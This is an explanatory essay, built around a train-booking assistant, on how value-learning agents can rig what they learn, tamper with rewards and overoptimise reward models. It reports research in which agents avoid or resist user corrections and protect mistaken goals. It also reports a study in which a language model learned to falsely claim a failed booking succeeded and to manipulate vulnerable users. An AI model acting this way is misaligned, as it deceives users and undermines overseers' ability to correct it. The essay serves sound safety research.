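A passenger's answers depend partly on when and how her assistant asks. She may say that she wants to save money if it asks on Sunday evening, while she is paying her bills, but that she wants comfort if it asks on Monday morning, on a crowded platform. Suppose the assistant measures its success by whichever answer it gets. If cheap trains are easier to find than comfortable ones, it can expect a higher score by asking on Sundays.

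Armstrong and colleagues worked out in 2020 that a learning agent's motive to steer what it learns depends on whether its actions can affect which reward function it ends up with.

### Which reward function the agent maximises

They define a learning process broadly, as any rule that assigns each reward function a probability, P(*R* | history), given the agent's complete history of actions and observations. Bayes' rule qualifies, and so does a rule of adopting whatever goal the last speaker stated.

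The agent then maximises the reward it expects under the reward function it will end up with:

value of a policy = sum over histories of P(history | policy) × [sum over *R* of P(*R* | history) × *R*(history)].

A policy affects this total in two ways. It changes what happens in the world, which is the purpose of planning. It also changes the history the agent learns from, and therefore which reward functions get the most weight.

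Judging future actions by the agent's present estimate would avoid the second effect, but it would also make the agent avoid learning. Armstrong showed this in 2015 with an agent that is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if baking is right, and each death is worth 1 if killing is right. The agent can also ask which is right and then act on the answer. By its present estimate, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking is equally likely to lead to either, so it is worth 1 on average, and the agent causes three deaths without asking. Under the formula above, asking is worth 1 or 3 depending on the answer, which averages 2, so the agent asks.

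### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The formula still allows manipulation. In the main example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the career that the parent names. Succeeding in banking is easier, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The child's rule has different properties depending on what the child believes the parents will say.

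| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

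A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine how likely each reward function is to be right, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts:

P(*R* | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(*R* | world) × P(world | history).

When the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the child's world. The child can learn it by asking either parent, but can't change it by choosing which one to ask.

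Being unriggable is a weaker condition. Take the average of the reward functions that the agent might end up with, weighted by their probabilities:

expected reward function = sum over histories of P(history | policy) × [sum over *R* of P(*R* | history) × *R*].

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise, the agent can shift the average by acting differently, and the process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

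If the parents answer independently, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will become certain that banking is right by asking the mother, or that medicine is right by asking the father. No fact about that world could make both answers certain, so the choice of parent must determine which career the child concludes is right.

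In the last row of the table, the child knows both answers in advance, so it picks a career by choosing which parent to ask. It will even give up reward to get the easier career. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. Asking her is then worth 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks her, even though that is the worse choice by both a banker's standards and a doctor's.

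Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process, when following its best policy, never gives up reward in this way under every reward function it might learn. They also show that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy do so. A designer may therefore test a riggable agent with one set of goals, see nothing wrong, and find the fault when the goals change. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post introducing the paper, warns that even an agent that starts with a prior and updates it on evidence may be able to manipulate the process.

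### How an agent can exploit an unriggable process

In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. On heads, the agent plays white and is rewarded if white wins, and on tails, it plays black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the reward without changing which side it will play.

The process is unriggable, because the agent has an even chance of ending up with either reward function whether or not it reverses them. But if it reverses them, it is rewarded for losing, and losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent reverses its reward and deliberately loses.

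Armstrong had found a similar gap in 2015. He first proposed "conservation of expected ethics", the condition that an agent's actions should never change the probability it expects to give to each view of what is right. He then returned to the agent that is unsure whether cakes or deaths are right. This time it can produce three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and it will find out which is which before it acts. It plans to produce the easy one, which is worth 1.5 on average because each is equally likely to be right. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that the right choice is the hard one. If it listens, it will produce one of the right thing, worth 1, so it prefers not to listen. The agent avoids learning even though the condition holds, since the chance that cakes are right is a half either way.

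Armstrong's stricter condition applies given any further fact, such as which option is easy. It also rules out the chess trick, because given that the coin lands heads, reversing the reward changes the chance that the agent should want white to win from 1 to 0. Armstrong said he didn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and that the condition might be too strict to be useful.

Even an uninfluenceable process needs sensible assumptions about how facts relate to values. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, that leads to the same best behaviour. Since the chess process is unriggable, some uninfluenceable process would also make the agent throw the game. The assumptions behind these matching processes can be very odd. For the child whose parents answer independently,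 one matching process has the rule that if both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. The definition of an uninfluenceable process allows such assumptions, so designers have to rule them out themselves.

### Three faults in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these agents on a version of the career example set on a grid of twelve squares. The agent starts between a pile of money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function. Each move costs 0.1. The father stands one square away and the mother two squares away in the other direction. The agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. If it reaches neither, it stays evenly split between the two careers.

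The researchers trained this standard agent with Q-learning, a common method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. They compared it with a "counterfactual" agent, for which the right career is the one it would hear about if it walked straight to the mother. They used that career as the correct answer when scoring both agents.

| What the agents believe | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | The counterfactual agent's true score |
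|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

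In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its learning process counts only answers it has heard, so it takes four extra moves to hear hers. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

The second case is more worrying. The agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, which would leave it with at most 0.9. As long as it asks neither of them, it can value the money at half of what a banker would. So it avoids asking and takes the money, even though the money is worth nothing by the standard that both parents would have given it.

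In the third case, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, it goes for the wrong object and loses 0.3 in moves. This result depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would do well and the counterfactual agent would do badly. The first two faults don't depend on this, because the extra walk in the first case wastes reward under both careers and the parents agree in the second.

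The researchers designed the grid to produce these faults, so the results don't show how often they occur elsewhere. But ordinary reward maximisation is enough to make the agent avoid a question, even if it can't deceive anyone. It has also led language models, which are larger systems, to mislead the people rating them.

### Learning what people would have said

The counterfactual agent is one case of a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain the method with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can't change that function, but an agent told to maximise whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. If people instead tell the agent to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had they never switched the agent on, it can still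 put in its own message, but that message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

To apply the method, the designer picks a fixed default policy and asks what the agent would have learned by following it:

P(*R* | world) = sum over histories of P(history | default policy, world) × P(*R* | history).

For the train assistant, the default policy might be to ask her one plainly worded question at noon on the first day of each month. The assistant then tries to satisfy the preference she would express in reply. It can still ask her about money on a Sunday evening, but getting a more favourable answer then no longer helps it, except as evidence of what she would have said at noon.

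The assistant has to predict an answer that its user may never give. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note that it can learn to do this if the causes of her answers are stable and work the same way under the default policy as under its actual one. But they add that the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the assistant books a run of tight connections, she misses one, and she says she never wants to change trains again. Under the default policy, where the assistant only asks its monthly question, she would have kept her old view that changes are fine. The assistant may therefore keep booking them, even though one of the main reasons to let people correct an agent is so that they can react to what it does.

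Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's behaviour will affect whether and how people modify it. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. If they could specify all of this correctly, they would have less need for an agent that learns on the job. The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change, though they don't propose one.

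A critic on an online forum argued that the mathematical property doesn't guarantee what its name suggests. In his example, an agent's reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles, and its learning process gives that reward function a probability of 1 whatever happens. Nothing the agent does can change its reward function, so the process meets the definition, yet the agent has a strong motive to inject the teacher with drugs that make her smile. He also worried that if people's feedback can clearly be influenced, a prior that rules this out must rest on strange assumptions about the world, with unpredictable effects on what the agent does.

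The smiling example is correct, but it shows a limit of the definition more than a mistake in it. Armstrong and colleagues set out to stop the agent from choosing its own goal, and the smiling agent's bad goal came from its designers. An uninfluenceable process can protect a goal from the agent whether the goal is good or bad. Everitt and colleagues add that even an agent learning the right goal may go too far to get information, for example by forcefully interrogating people about their preferences.

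### Paying the agent for changing its values

Armstrong's 2015 paper takes a different approach. It lets the agent's values change and removes any gain or loss from the change. Suppose the agent is maximising a reward function *u* when it receives a signal to switch to *v*. From then on it maximises

*v* − E(*v* | the switch happens) + E(*u* | the switch fails).

E is the expected value at the moment of the switch. The agent loses the value it expects from its new goal and gains the value it would have expected from its old one. For this to make sense, the switch must have some chance of failing, so Armstrong passes the signal through a random device that very occasionally blocks it permanently.

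Suppose the train assistant is pursuing low fares and expects to score 8 on that goal. The passenger is about to tell it to pursue comfort, on which it expects to score 6. After the switch, its total would be its comfort score − 6 + 8, which it expects to equal 8. It also expects 8 without the switch, so it has no reason to avoid her instruction. Nor does it have a reason to seek an easier goal, because if it arranged to be judged on one where it expected to score 10, the formula would subtract 10 and add 8.

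Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues *u* fully until the switch and *v* fully afterwards, and gains nothing by hastening or preventing the switch. Unlike an uninfluenceable process, this method lets people change the agent's goal while it runs. They only have to specify which signals count as legitimate, and the agent can still resist other signals.

The agent considers only its present goal, which can harm its later goals. Suppose that an assistant is trying to save its user money, but knows that tomorrow she will ask it to prioritise comfort instead. Today it can save her one pound by buying a non-refundable annual ticket that is valid only on slow trains. It buys the ticket, because a tiny gain for the old goal outweighs any loss to the new one. Armstrong says that indifference requires this behaviour, but that the behaviour may still be undesirable.

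The agent also has no reason to preserve the machinery that updates its values. It might take the machinery apart if it needed the materials, or create helpers without it. It also has no reason to ask questions to learn the human's values. Designers can add a preference for learning, but this upsets the balance that made the agent indifferent. An agent in an assistance game does have a reason to seek the human's answers, though it may stop listening once it is sure of her values.

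### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues study reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. The agent might edit the program that computes the reward, or influence the feedback used to train that program. To find out when an agent has a motive to tamper, they draw causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first can affect the second.

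The diagram for the train assistant over two days has arrows along two routes from Monday's action to Tuesday's reward:

- Monday's action → Tuesday's journey → Tuesday's reward.
- Monday's action → the reward function stored on Tuesday → Tuesday's reward.

The designers want the agent to earn reward by the first route, improving her journey. The second route exists because what the agent does on Monday can affect how she corrects it, and the corrected reward function then scores Tuesday's journey. Everitt and colleagues use a general rule that an agent can have a motive to change something only if a route runs from its actions through that thing to its reward. Removing the second route therefore removes the agent's motive to influence her corrections, however capable it is. If the route remains, the diagram shows only that such a motive is possible.

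One way to remove the agent's direct incentive to change its reward function is to have it judge every plan by the reward function it holds now. On Monday, the assistant scores Tuesday's imagined journey with Monday's reward function, so changing the stored function no longer changes the score directly. But Monday's action can still affect the score indirectly. It can affect Tuesday's reward function, which guides Tuesday's booking, which affects Wednesday's journey, and the assistant judges that journey by Monday's reward function too. If the assistant takes this indirect effect into account, it has an incentive to keep its reward function unchanged.

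Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the agent. One takes into account that a changed reward function will change its later actions. The other plans as though it will keep following its present reward function, although at each step it will actually follow whatever reward function it has then.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a grid in which a user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. Two other squares let the agent flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself. They worked out what an ideal planner of each kind would do.

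| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and allows for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Neither avoids the user nor flips the rewards, and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence about what the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
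| Uses the reward function it would have had if it had gone to the user and stayed there | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second agent protects its goal from tampering, as its designers asked, even though the goal is mistaken. The third accepts the correction because it doesn't consider the effect on its later behaviour. But it also has no reason to seek the correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would collect rocks instead of going to the user. The fourth agent would go, provided it trusts the user's information. But like any agent that interprets orders, it could dismiss a good correction if its model of the user is wrong.

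Which of the two current-reward agents is better depends on whether designers worry more about accidental damage to the reward function or about being unable to change it. An engineer may choose between them without realizing it when picking a standard learning method. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, take into account later changes to the reward function, while Q-learning, which assumes the best next action, ignores them.

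They also suggest a combination in which the agent learns about its goal through an uninfluenceable process but ignores the possibility that people will change that process. The agent can then plan for corrections it expects, and has no reason to resist people who step in when the process goes wrong. The results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the reward function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

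An agent can also corrupt the information that goes into its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy, from Hibbard, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows. An agent that taped up a picture knows that the picture isn't a diamond. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

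### Filtering what the agent learns from

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging changes by current values into a filter for training data. Their agent has a reward model and an estimate of long-run reward, and both keep learning. Each new training example records a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation. The agent handles it as follows:

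1. It compares the reward with the one its reward model predicted. If they are close, it accepts the example without further checks.
2. Otherwise it makes two copies of itself. It trains one on its existing data and the other on the same data plus the new example, for the same number of steps.
3. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores the behaviour with its present reward model and long-run estimate.
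4. It keeps the example if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the example and starts the task again.

The agent first needs some training data in which nobody exploits the flaw in the reward. Without such data, it cannot tell progress from exploitation.

The researchers tested the method in four small grids and on three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Every task gave extra reward for something its designers didn't want. In one grid, the agent is supposed to move a box upwards, but a square at the bottom gives a false bonus of 5, and pursuing it repeatedly requires moving the box down. A simulated running robot gets a bonus that imitates a faulty sensor when it drops its front end close to the ground at high speed.

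Ordinary learning agents exploited these flaws. In all seven tasks, the filtered agent never saw the true reward but ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on it. In a version of the box task where the bonus didn't interfere with moving the box up, the filter accepted every example and the agent learned the best policy.

Much of this benefit may come from the initial data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the filter and froze the reward model after its first training, the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The filter made a clear difference in a grid where a shortcut carries a penalty that the agent sees only when a supervisor is present. In that task, nine of ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In the remaining task, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The filter worked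 there only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the real tomatoes, so the comparison wasn't fair to the frozen model.

Comparing the agent just before and just after a single training step did not reliably prevent exploitation. The agent's behaviour changes only once its long-run estimate is higher for the new behaviour, and by then a check based on that estimate will accept the change. Training the copies for longer shows how an example would change behaviour before the agent's own estimate has shifted. This made training on the simulated robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The filter also became less reliable when the full task looked different from the initial data, even if the only difference was that the grid showed ten supervisors instead of one.

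### Would the filter reject a correction the agent needs?

Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that seems to rule this out. If the agent's scores for both copies are within *ε* of their true values, the filter never rejects an example that would improve true performance by more than 2*ε*, and never accepts one that would reduce it by more than 2*ε*. The guarantee is useful when the value model is nearly right. When the model is badly wrong, *ε* is large and the filter can reject a large improvement.

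When the train assistant first came into conflict with its passenger, it gave cheapness a weight of 0.7 and she gave it 0.4. Suppose learning from her correction would make the assistant book the direct train in future.

| | Score by the assistant's present estimate | Score by her own weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the correction and books the slow train | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Learns from it and books the direct train | 5.2 | 6.4 |

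The filter compares 5.2 with 7.2 and rejects the correction, which would have made her journeys better by 1.0. This is consistent with the guarantee. The assistant's estimate for the slow train is wrong by 1.8, so the filter may reject any improvement smaller than 3.6. If her next correction has the same effect, the filter will reject that too, and the assistant will never learn what its error is.

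The filter readily accepts evidence about how to achieve what the agent already values, such as a faster way to find cheap tickets. It tends to reject evidence that the agent values the wrong thing, because acting on that evidence looks worse according to the agent's current values. In the researchers' rocks-and-diamonds task, a switch changes the reward for moving a rock from −1 to +10, and the filter rejects the resulting examples. A user who had decided that rocks were valuable after all could produce exactly the same examples.

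The researchers acknowledge that a poor initial value model can entrench bad preferences, and that the filter will let an exploit through if the value model already favours it. Their experiments started with data that pointed towards the intended goal, so they didn't test whether an agent with a mistaken goal could recover. Because the filter accepts any reward close to the predicted one without a check, small corrections might get through, but so could a gradual drift towards a bad goal.

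The company could instead filter only the data that the assistant gathers itself, and let the passenger's own corrections bypass the filter. The assistant would then learn from her cancellation, but would also regain its reason to ask her about money on Sunday evenings. The company could remove that opportunity by fixing the time and wording of questions so that the assistant can't alter them. The assistant could still influence her answers through the trains it books between questions, since those can change what she wants.

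## When the agent pursues its value model instead of human values

Even if the company fixes the timing and wording of every question so that the train assistant can no longer steer its passenger's answers, the assistant can still book bad trains because its value model contains errors. A search for the journey with the highest score tends to find journeys that the model overrates. If the search goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

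### How searching selects errors

Suppose the model's score for each journey is the journey's true value to the passenger plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

The scores have a variance of 2, so they spread 1.41 times as widely as the true values. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, the highest of 100 averages 2.51 and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Multiplying these averages by 1.41 gives the expected score of the assistant's highest-scoring journey, which is about 2.2 with 10 journeys, 3.5 with 100 and 4.6 with 1,000.

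Only half of that is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors, which with averages of zero is

expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error).

Here the share is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or a half. If the errors had half the standard deviation, it would be 80 per cent. The assistant overrates the journeys it picks, even though it doesn't overrate journeys in general.

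If errors are normally distributed, a wider search still helps the passenger. The true value of the chosen journey rises from 1.1 to 1.8 to 2.3, although the assistant's overestimate grows just as fast. This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common, as they would be if the fare feed sometimes listed an £80 ticket at 80p.

A journey could score 10 because its true value is 5 and the error is 5, or because its true value is 0 and the error is 10. If errors are normally distributed, the first explanation is about 70 billion times as likely as the second, because two fairly unusual draws are far more common than one extremely unusual draw. If errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed example, the second explanation is about 70,000 times as likely, so a very high score mostly indicates a large error.

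| Journeys searched | Top score, normal errors | True value of the choice, normal errors | True value of the choice, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

If the value model's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, an assistant that searches 1,000 journeys does hardly better than one that picks at random. It does no worse than random only because the errors are independent of the true values. If the model overrates bad journeys most, for example because it doesn't account for the replacement bus that makes a ticket cheap, a wider search can leave the traveller worse off than a random choice would.

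### The measured curves

Researchers need the true reward to measure overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

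They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability, and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one would rarely have given. For best-of-*n* sampling it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

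best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

*α* reflects the early gains, and *β* reflects how quickly errors overtake them. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at *d* = *α*/*β*. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, the score peaks at a divergence of 6.25 and loses the whole gain by 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

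They point out that independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because with such errors the gold score would never fall. More comparisons and larger reward models both raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits training methods that use no separate reward model.

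Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of feedback limits the gain. Suppose true rewards have standard deviation *σ*, people have made *M* comparisons, a share *p* of all possible answers is relevant to a new request, and the policy may move a divergence *K* from its starting point. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

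*σ* × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*)).

Once *K* passes the second quantity, optimising further can't raise this limit. Collecting more feedback raises it slowly; if half the answers are relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41 per cent. The proof assumes that each answer's reward is independent of every other's, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise from the answers compared to others, but a formula of this shape still fitted the team's experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

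Overoptimisation has also occurred with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta trained to play characters in its chat apps. On conversations from users, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. In a week-long test, engagement was 2.9 per cent lower among people who used version 12 than in the control group.

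The team then kept the reward model's win rate below 65 per cent, and the next three versions increased engagement again. A single failed release is weak evidence for setting the limit at 65 per cent. Engagement is a better measure than the reward model's score, but it is still only a proxy for what users value, since someone may talk to a chatbot for longer than she would like.

### Retraining on what the new policy produces

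A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those it learned from, and optimisation pushes the policy towards such outputs. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new judgements on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again.

The train example shows why this helps. Suppose the assistant finds the ten highest-scoring journeys out of 1,000, the passenger rates those ten accurately, and the assistant books her favourite. With normal errors, the expected true value of the booking rises from 2.3 to about 3.0, compared with 3.2 for a perfect value model. With Cauchy errors, it rises from almost nothing to about 1.6. Only ten ratings help this much because the assistant collects them on the journeys where its errors matter most.

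Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a small language model. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences, covering 1,000 instructions per round. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. The researchers varied three choices:

- whether each reward model trained on all the preferences so far, only the latest, or a fixed-size sample from every round;
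- whether the policy optimised the latest reward model or a combination of all of them;
- whether each round restarted from the original policy, continued from the last one, or started somewhere in between.

After one round, policies past a divergence of about 200 had gold scores below zero. After four rounds, policies that restarted from the original each round still had positive scores beyond that divergence. Training on all the preferences worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

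Retraining the reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round from a point between the original policy and the last one led to steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting from the original policy was safest, but it limits how far the policy can improve because it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

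Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design. Even in the best one, the distribution of the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's again once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. The models were small by current standards, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. The gold model's answers were also correct by definition, so the experiment tested only whether new feedback can fix a value model that has learned the wrong values from good feedback.

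### Feedback that is itself misleading

New feedback can't correct earlier feedback if it contains the same errors. Suppose the passenger rates each journey from its confirmation message, some messages make a journey sound better than it is, and the value model learns to predict her ratings perfectly. If she rates the top ten of 1,000 journeys again, she gives them the same inflated ratings, and the assistant books the same journey. With normally distributed errors, that journey's true value stays at 2.3 however many times she repeats the ratings.

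*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what a language model learns from such ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those rated best and fewer like those rated worst.

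In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In other settings it learned to agree with extreme political views, to leave out the risks of harmful choices, and to encourage people who wanted to use drugs or steal. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

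The researchers then let only some users reward bad advice. In therapy-like conversations, they described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and had everyone else rate the model sensibly. When only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. It picked them out using background details in the conversation, even when those details didn't mention gullibility. A company that checked average behaviour would see almost nothing wrong. The model doesn't need to plan any of this, unlike an agent that exploits a riggable learning process.

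The researchers tried two fixes. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this data made up 75 per cent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved scores on standard tests. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about a failed booking, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

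Standard tests also missed most of the damage. Scores for flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and they matched the original model's when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation. Inspecting conversations from the training setting was better at revealing blatant harm but missed some of the subtler behaviour.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in products. Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and they acknowledge that some of the ratings were unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real people would give such ratings. That seems likely for the booking task, where anyone who can't see the error might thank the assistant, but less certain for the therapy conversations. Ratings given after the trip would reveal a missing ticket, but delayed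 ratings of therapy conversations might come too late to catch harmful advice.

Later work on real products has found milder problems with user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on "love" reactions to Meta's chatbot. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly to them. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and relied mainly on trained annotators, using predictions of thumbs-up reactions and continued conversation only to select training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that ordinary users can also deliberately make a model give false information with a small amount of malicious feedback. These studies do not establish how often deployed models single out vulnerable people.

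A company may not notice either fault if it checks only how well its model's predictions match what people want. In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) study agents that lose reward when their predicted outcomes differ from a preferred distribution of outcomes. They note that adjusting the predictor merely to resemble the preferences can shrink the measured mismatch without changing the actual outcomes.

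For example, suppose the passenger wants 90 per cent of her trains to arrive on time, and the assistant correctly predicts that 60 per cent will. The KL divergence between the prediction and her preference is 0.31. If training changes the prediction to 90 per cent, the divergence drops to zero, but 40 per cent of her trains still arrive late. Wu and colleagues didn't test this in an experiment, and the designer sets the preferences in their method, but the example still gives a reason to check predictions against actual arrivals.

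### Could a capable agent turn small errors into a catastrophe?

If the errors are independent, the train assistant can expect at worst to book an average train. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective would tend to do far worse. They consider what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

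Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with a random policy will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would do everything in its power to reach some arbitrary outcome, which might look nothing like the world as we know it. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V* between these two cases.

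They then ask how much information about the true reward the agent's objective must contain to keep it above the threshold. The answer, in bits, is at least

(1 ÷ *a*) × *D*(*V*, *ε*).

*a* measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. *ε* is close to zero when optimising a random objective reliably produces almost nothing of value. *D* is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability *V* and one that does so with probability *ε*.

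If *V* is 0.5 and *ε* is 0.001, *D* is about 4 bits. If *a* is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. Each comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons. *D* is divided by *a* because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to cover many. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger, since describing one outcome in full might take terabytes, and the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes.

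The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, that the agent then finds the best possible policy for that objective, and that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is. Its most doubtful assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, since a passenger who hates one arrival after midnight will probably hate the next.

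Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem that groups equally good outcomes into clusters. If all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable in the same circumstances, the required information doesn't fall. But the theorem still treats the clusters as unrelated, whereas people's preferences often follow patterns across very different situations. An agent that learned those patterns might need much less information. The theorems therefore show a way catastrophe can happen, but not how likely it is for an agent that generalises well.

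The conclusion also depends on how bad an average outcome is. In the model that Aouad and colleagues use, an agent that selects purely on error gets an average answer, which is no worse than the original policy's. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent chooses among everything it could do to the world, and almost all of those outcomes are much worse than the present. The first model fits an assistant that picks from a timetable, but the second becomes more relevant as an agent gains more ways to act.

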